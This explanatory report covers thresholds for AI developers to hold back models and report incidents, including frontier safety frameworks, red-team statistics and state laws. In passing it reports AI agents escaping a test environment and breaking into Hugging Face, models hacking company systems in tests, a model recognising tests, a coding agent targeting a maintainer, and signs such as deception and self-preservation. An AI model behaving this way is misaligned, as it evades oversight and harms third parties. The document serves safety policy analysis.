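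In the earlier example of four levels of approval, each level passed on 90% of true signals and half of false ones. Suppose that 5% of the signals reaching each level, true and false alike, stopped there only because nobody dealt with them in time. If those signals instead move up automatically after half an hour, the share of true signals that reach the top rises from 66% to 81%, and the share of false ones from 6% to 9%. No case then takes more than two hours.

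Default escalation, which passes unread cases to senior staff, is weakest when staff are overloaded. Many unread cases then move up at once, so senior staff receive the most false alarms when they have the least time. Staff may also close cases without reading them to keep the queue short. On Deepwater Horizon, the bridge officer could acknowledge each gas alarm by pressing a button, without deciding whether the crew was in danger. Default escalation helps only if closing a case requires more thought than acknowledging those alarms did.

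DORA comes close to this design, but slow classification can postpone its reporting deadline. A firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. But under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 23 October 2024, a firm that has not classified the incident within 24 hours can report it within four hours of eventually doing so. Under a true default rule, the incident would count as major after 24 hours unless the firm had shown that it was not. The 15-minute limit at US nuclear plants is stricter because it starts when the instruments show the condition.

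### Retraction without penalty

People will warn earlier if they can withdraw a mistaken warning without being punished for it. Take the official whom the public blames equally for a false alarm and a miss, and who therefore waits for a 50% probability. If a prompt retraction removed nine tenths of the blame for a false alarm, the official's threshold would fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

That is still above society's threshold of 1% in the same example, but much closer to it.

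If a firm finds that an incident it reported under DORA never met the criteria, it in effect retracts the report by telling the regulator that it has reclassified the incident (European Commission, *Article 5 Reclassification of major ICT-related incidents*, 2025). The first report needs only the most important information, so a firm can send it before it fully understands the problem. These rules make it easier for a firm to report early, but they don't protect an employee whose manager is angry about a false alarm. Nuclear inspectors go further by not penalising a reasonable declaration that the plant later retracts.

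Retraction works best for notifications, where the recipient has done little more than open a file. It cannot bring back a patient who died in an evacuation or quickly restore a country's lost trade. If senders face no consequences for false alarms, they have no reason to check the evidence first, and recipients have to check it instead.

### Scoring both errors

An organisation that records only its false alarms will keep finding reasons to raise the threshold. To judge the threshold fairly, it also has to look for misses. Some are obvious, such as a patch of ice that causes a crash without warning, but others may never be discovered, such as a spy who passes a polygraph.

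Two-stage screening narrows the search for misses. In the earlier example, the system misses about six cases of ice, and five of them are among the 4,900 checks that the first test flagged and the second cleared. If misses would otherwise go unnoticed, a thorough review of 1,000 of those 4,900 checks would find about one. A review of 1,000 checks chosen at random from all those that raised no alert would find one only about 6% of the time.

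An organisation can also test its rules on past events, as Edelstein and colleagues did. This measures both false alarms and late warnings, but the people applying the rules may recognise famous cases, and the test leaves out the pressures that delay real warnings.

An alert is hardest to score when it can prevent the event it warns about. If terrorists abandon an attack because of extra police patrols, the alert looks like a false alarm. Shapiro and Cohen note that none of the eight orange alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell, but this doesn't prove that all eight were mistaken. The 2009 task force recommended telling the public after each alert what had happened to the threat, though officials would sometimes have to admit that they did not know.

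## When should an AI developer hold back a model?

An AI developer that holds back a model may never learn whether it was right to. Holding back a safe model is a false alarm that deprives people of a useful tool, while releasing one that criminals use to break into hospital computers is a miss. The largest developers therefore decide in advance which abilities would worry them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. The developer delays or cancels a release only if those safeguards are missing or too weak.

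### Google's safety buffer

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the hacking level, for example, if it would help attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level. The gap between them is the safety buffer.

The process has four steps:

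1. Before the first public release of a new top model, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test abilities that an attacker would need. It repeats them for later versions that are substantially more capable.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level.
3. They draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they find the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead.
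4. If the model has reached the critical level, Google releases it only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, based partly on a written argument called a safety case.

The buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover any progress made before the developer can respond. Suppose the critical level is a test score of 80 and each month's models score 5 points higher than the last. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to build safeguards. A model just below the alert threshold today could have successors 25 points better before the safeguards are ready, so the threshold should be no higher than 55. If the rate of progress doubled, the threshold would have to fall to 30, or to 50 if the developer also began testing every month. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when progress makes the buffer too small.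 The buffer also has to allow for outsiders who get better performance from a model than the testers did.

Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for hacking but did not reach the critical level, so Google released it in November 2025 and kept its safeguards in place. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first model to meet the alert threshold, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that a later model met it too.

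In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, would be approaching the critical level for hacking without safeguards (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). The alert had therefore come at least ten months earlier, which is useful lead time. But once several models in a row have met an alert threshold, meeting it doesn't show how much of the buffer is left. Google needed the newer, harder challenges to learn that.

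Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced Google that it had not. Before it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, Google revised its framework to put more weight on likely real-world harm and less on ability alone. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, presented the revision as a way to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions.

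Google may have corrected a false alarm by changing its threshold. But a developer that can move a threshold after its model has crossed it will be tempted to do so, and outsiders can judge the change only if they can see the old and new thresholds and the reasons for the change. Google kept using safeguards against biological misuse, so its change had little immediate effect on protection.

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. According to frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. One covers help with weapons that could do significant harm. Another covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Unlike an alert threshold,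 which warns that a larger danger may be close, a tracked level marks a smaller danger that already exists. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level for stealth.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI applies them during development as well as at release, because such a model is dangerous even while only employees are using it. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during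 tests.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with similar rules. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. A February 2026 revision separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

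OpenAI and Google still tie stronger safeguards to named levels of ability, while Anthropic now relies more on a regular overall judgement. The difference is limited because Google also relies on judgement: "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the framework does not name the people or set a numerical limit. thezvi argues that overall judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that treats safety as a formality. He thinks the three companies' actual decisions have been reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

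### How much a clean test proves

A developer that relies on safeguards has to test whether they work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the cost rule to tests in which people send a model dangerous requests and count its harmful answers. The loss ratio is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The developer should release the model only if

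odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1 / loss ratio

If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a developer should hold a model back when the odds that it is dangerous are higher than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of the test prompts, and an acceptable model does so half as often. A run of *n* prompts with no harmful answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

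((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. The table assumes that the developer initially considers the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| Harmful answers from an unsafe model | Chance that it gives none in 520 prompts | Probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe | Clean prompts needed for a loss ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 915 |
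| 0.1% | 59% | 44% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 49% | 92,097 |

The clean result in the last row is almost worthless, because both kinds of model would nearly always produce it. Yet a model with a harm rate of 0.01% would give about 100 harmful answers to a million such requests. If each could help someone build a weapon, the test provides very little evidence about the danger that matters most.

Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 requires only 50% more prompts, but testing for a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. Developers and critics can therefore disagree widely about the loss ratio and still agree that 520 prompts are too few for rare harms.

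The exact numbers depend on several assumptions, including the developer's initial estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe. In the first row, a developer that started at 10% would need about 480 clean prompts instead of 915, and one that started at 1% would need two clean prompts. The initial estimate can therefore matter more than the test, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to choose a low estimate.

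Another assumption is that an acceptable model does half as much harm as an unsafe one. If an acceptable model did none, 459 clean prompts would be enough in the first row. If it did 90% as much, the developer would need about 4,600, because the two models would be hard to tell apart.

Kaur also treats the prompts as independent, although test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If each request has 25 versions and the answers to them have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The test prompts also have to resemble the requests the model will get after release. Kaur compared two test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

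Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert who adapts each request to the last answer would get harmful help from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three separate failures are enough for a loss ratio of 100. The developer can confirm the 90% figure only by trying the same method on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that almost no developers report the results of this check.

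A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies. thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Google models, and that evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

Kaur's calculation fits tests of how often a model does harm. In tests of what a model can do, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that breaks into a secure network once, in a way that testers can repeat, clearly has the ability, but one that fails 1,000 times may only have needed better tools or instructions.

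### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A test that finds no danger does little to prove that a model is safe, so developers have to choose what to do when test results are inconclusive. Under a precautionary trigger, they add safeguards unless they can show that the danger is low. The alternative is to add safeguards only once there is evidence that the model is dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the safeguards for its third AI Safety Level as a precaution. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The company says that some of its models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but that it was unsure whether they had passed them.

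Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that pre-set thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test does not mean that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, so the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the trial's results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end, and no choice of threshold can remove this detection delay.

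Whether a precaution is justified depends partly on how burdensome it is. Anthropic found the 2025 safeguards manageable, so even a small chance of danger could justify them. But Anthropic cites a RAND report as calling the strictest standard, protection against theft by the most capable governments, "currently not possible". A company that had to meet that standard whenever it could not rule out danger would have to stop developing its best models, and only a much higher probability of danger would justify that.

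The phrase "cannot rule out" also leaves the probability unspecified. One developer might use it for a 2% chance and another for 30%. As models improve and easy tests stop being informative, the phrase may eventually apply to every new model. Developers would then need another way to tell which models deserve more than the usual safeguards.

OpenAI's model Astra provides a case where the early warning proved correct.

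| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level for hacking |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes a result that supports the rating |

In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access, according to Khaleej Times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI strengthened the model's encryption and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test it. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, these precautions would have slowed work for a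 few weeks. Waiting for OpenAI's own final assessment would have left Astra under weaker security for another 25 days, or 116 days if OpenAI had waited for the institute's result.

The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is strong evidence of ability, but the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

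The result also exposes a problem with safety buffers. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network, and until April, the institute had not seen any model beat even its small, weakly defended one. A test that one model always fails and a later one always passes gives developers no advance warning. To get it, they need tests at several levels of difficulty, or a score for how far a model gets before it fails.

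### Should the threshold measure ability or risk?

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A risk threshold would cap the probability of harm, for example by allowing at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

A risk threshold fits the cost rule better than a capability threshold does. A very capable model behind good filters may be safer than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify. A risk threshold can account for this, as well as for how many people will use the model and what attackers can already do without it. It also lets a developer compare very different dangers on one scale.

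The risk of the most serious harms is hard to estimate because they have little or no history. Suppose a developer estimates that each year there is a 1–10% chance that a capable group attempts an attack, a 1–10% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 1–10% chance that the attack then succeeds because of the model's help. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk between one in a million and one in 1,000. The limit of one in 100,000 lies inside that range, so a developer could justify either releasing the model or holding it back by changing its guesses slightly. Outsiders also cannot check a guess about how many terrorists will attempt an attack as easily as they can repeat a capability test.

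Google combines the two. To set its critical level for hacking, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. Google then tests models' capabilities against that level. It calls its estimates of harm from biological and similar weapons highly uncertain, and does not quantify the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that even for cyberattacks, developers find it hard to set thresholds and test models against them.

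For now, it seems best to choose the threshold using rough risk estimates and to apply it using repeatable tests. The people who set the threshold can still get it wrong, as can happen with the emergency action levels at nuclear plants.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

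The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. This supports Anthropic's main reason for the restriction, since an attacker has to exploit a flaw to do damage. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, so defenders may have gained less from their early access than the announcement suggested.

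On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic ended the restriction because it had found a way to limit the danger. It had not found that the original concern was mistaken, so the release does not show that April's decision was a false alarm.

The restriction lasted about two months, and whether that helped depends on how quickly defenders could use the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of AI-discovered flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. If most repairs take longer than two months, a longer restriction would protect more systems, but faster repairs would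 do so without keeping the model from other users.

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. On 30 September 2026, it gave the model first to trusted security organisations, according to The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. About two weeks later, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Argon was available in the Gemini app and Google was restricting its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same way.

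Releasing a model to defenders first reduces the harm from a false alarm. Google says Argon found a flaw that had exposed personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that other leading models had missed it. If Google had held Argon back from everyone, the hospitals would have lost that benefit. This approach works less well for biological weapons, because defenders cannot fix weaknesses in the human body as they can fix flaws in software.

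Restricted access has drawbacks too, because the developer chooses who gets the model, and smaller organisations that also face attacks may have to wait. During the Astra assessment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working towards general release because he did not think it was a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". He was also defending OpenAI's commercial interest, but people without access are still at a disadvantage.

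### How competition changes the cost of a false stop

A developer that holds back a dangerous model prevents less harm if a rival is about to release a similar one. It may also lose customers. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000, a delay would cause the public a loss of 10, and a second dangerous model would add no further harm.

| Situation | Cost of holding back | Loss prevented if the model is dangerous | Hold back if the probability of danger exceeds |
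|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has a similar model | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A rival has an 80% chance of releasing one anyway | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| The developer also loses customers worth 30 to it | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| All developers wait | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Losing customers raises the developer's threshold for holding back a model, but not society's, because most of the lost revenue goes to the rival. The loss falls on the developer, just as blame for raising an alarm falls on officials.

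Google's framework takes into account the effect in the second row. If another company's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That can be correct for one release, but it is dangerous if every developer reasons the same way. If two companies each expect the other to release, they can each conclude that holding back would achieve little, and both release a model that neither would have released alone. The assumption that a second model adds no harm is also optimistic, since the second model may have different weaknesses or reach different users.

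Google says some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them. Anthropic once hoped its thresholds would encourage this, because it could show rivals and governments that a model had crossed one. Ambiguous test results undermined that plan. Uncertainty was enough reason for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it is a weak argument for asking competitors to accept the same burden.

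### Waiting periods and capability limits

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The companies' leaders followed with proposals in the autumn. If every developer had to wait, no company would lose customers to a less cautious rival.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. The legislation would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

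A fixed wait gives slow evidence time to arrive. Ninety days would have covered OpenAI's 25-day assessment of Astra, but not the 116 days until the UK institute published its result. A long laboratory trial could take even longer. The wait does not depend on a test that might miss the danger, but it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones. If one model in 50 were dangerous, 49 of every 50 waits would be false alarms. That is acceptable only if the harm from a dangerous model is at least 49 times the harm from a wait, and the wait is long enough to discover the danger. Someone would also have to decide which models count as "much stronger", so the proposal still needs an alert threshold.

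On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

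Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a continuous score, so a limit based on it could include a safety buffer, which a pass-or-fail hacking test does not allow. But perplexity is only loosely connected to the harms the limits are meant to prevent. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate on the idea, and argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He expects that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A model could then become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

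Agreements may also benefit some companies more than others. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Outside testing and waiting periods do cost a small company more in proportion to its income. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce that burden, but a newcomer that built such a model would still have to wait, since its model could do as much harm as anyone else's.

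## When should an AI developer report an incident to government?

An unreleased model can still cause accidents while its developer tests it. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on two models, one of which OpenAI had not released. California already required developers to report serious incidents, but a state official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

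Reporting to a government agency is one of the less burdensome forms of escalation. A report may take a few hours to write, and often the agency only has to read it. The cost rule therefore suggests a low threshold, but US state laws set a high one, because most of their triggers require that someone has already been harmed.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

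- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
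- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. Gomez and colleagues quote a version of the first trigger that also includes property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower provisions.

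The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has passed a law with the same definition.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Gomez and colleagues point out that nearly every kind of serious incident in the Act requires actual harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets reporting deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity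 breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, except for deception | The developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours |
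| EU code of practice | Usually, but a serious security breach is enough | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The AI Act sets separate reporting deadlines of two to 15 days for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems.

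New York's reporting deadline is harder to postpone than California's. In New York, a developer that already has good reason to believe an incident has occurred cannot gain time by putting off its conclusion. California's law does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

Both state laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this rule covers only critical safety incidents. If a model has escaped and is about to hurt someone, the rule does not apply until the model hurts them, unless it also deceived its developer.

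### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a flowchart of escalation criteria would detect the incidents it was meant to catch. They based the criteria on AI laws and on rules from other fields, including health and finance.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
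| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
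| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

The flowchart has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Meeting criterion 3 leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Otherwise, an incident usually has to be severe and cross borders. These outcomes concern cooperation between governments, so a discarded incident might still deserve a report to a national agency.

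The researchers then applied the flowchart to ten incidents. For each one, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and with what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
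| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes 1.5 million access tokens and about 35,000 email addresses | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
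| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly does not alert the authorities to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A network linked to Russian intelligence plants propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. The results for Grok and for psychological harm are less convincing. Both qualified for escalation under the flowchart after many small cases were grouped together, but neither reached level 4 on the numerical scale in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the criteria have no rule for adding those up, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement.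 They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

The walkthrough also did not measure a false alarm rate, which would require running the criteria on a large number of harmless events. Even if the criteria had correctly dismissed ten out of ten harmless events, their false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. By comparison, Edelstein and colleagues' test of the international health rules included 129 events that turned out not to be of international concern.

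### Why serious incidents go unreported

Gomez and colleagues found four patterns in current rules that lead to missed incidents. The most basic is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see a model help someone design a weapon but have no way to see what that person does next. The researchers think reporting an incident before any harm occurs is justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

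Current rules also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The researchers score one such image at level 2 or 3, but millions of them at level 4 or 5. California's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", so a developer does not have to add such cases together.

Some legal thresholds for reporting are hard to apply, and others are very high. To know whether a model had infringed EU laws that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list all the relevant duties, decide what would violate each one and find signs of violations in its own data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to understand, but a data breach that caused psychological harm to some of 10,000 users could fall below both.

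Finally, the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Governments would receive constant alerts if every such case triggered an escalation, but they would not hear about a problem of this size if none did.

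### Escalating when the rate of harm changes

The researchers propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally. Banks already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

For chatbots this would take three steps. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. Developers, who now publish occasional studies, would then monitor those harms continuously. The third step, setting a tolerance such as a 10% rise above the normal rate, depends on the first two.

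With 500,000 cases a week, a 10% rise would mean 50,000 more people. Chance alone would typically change a count of that size by far less than 1%, so a purely statistical test would trigger alerts for changes too small to matter. The tolerance should instead depend on how much extra harm would justify an investigation. Most false alarms would probably come from changes in measurement. If OpenAI improved its detection software and found 15% more cases, the rate would appear to jump even though users were no worse off.

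The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose the number of cases grows by 5% a month and the developer compares each month with the one before. A 10% tolerance would never trigger an alert, even though there would be nearly 900,000 cases a week after a year. With a fixed baseline, the alert would come in the second month.

A rule based only on change would also treat the first 500,000 cases as normal. Gomez and colleagues would therefore make crossing some fixed limits reportable, along with sudden jumps and sustained increases. They warn that reliable baselines need much more data than exists outside the companies. Until there are common standards, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

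### Apollo's trigger and the warning levels

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed that a single event could require a report even if it caused no harm. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a safety case that uses a series of specific claims to argue that the model does not threaten national security. If the developer later discovered an event that weakened one of these claims, it would have to report the event within 24 hours.

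For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot give a non-expert meaningful help with an attack on critical infrastructure. If the developer found the model coaching someone to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if no power outage resulted.

Like a nuclear plant's emergency action levels, this approach lets people do much of the thinking in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. Ortega contrasts it with a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, under which staff must decide whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. The person on call may not know enough about water systems or hacking to judge that. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) presents the proposal as a way to avoid both missed threats and unnecessary alarms.

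How low the reporting threshold is depends on what "weakens" means, and Ortega does not specify a standard of evidence. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being false, and an event occurs that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The event raises the chance that the claim is false to about 2%. This weakens the claim, so on a literal reading the developer must report the event. If the agency wanted reports only when the chance reached 10%, the event would have to be 11 times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true to require a report.

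The proposal also rewards developers for claiming less, as Ortega acknowledges. If each claim has a 10% chance of being weakened in a year, a developer with 20 claims should expect two reports a year, while one with five should expect one every two years and would look safer only because it made fewer claims. Ortega suggests that an agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would solve this problem, but staff would again have to judge what counts as evidence against a broad claim.

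The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale for the overall danger that people will lose control of AI systems. The scale is based on seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
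| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

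Apollo's rule determines whether a developer must report a particular event, while these levels summarise many events. The two could work together, because nobody can tell whether incidents are isolated or widespread unless developers report them. On their own, the levels could fail as the US colour-coded terrorism scale did, because a change in level has little practical meaning until someone decides what each organisation must do in response.

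### The case against low triggers

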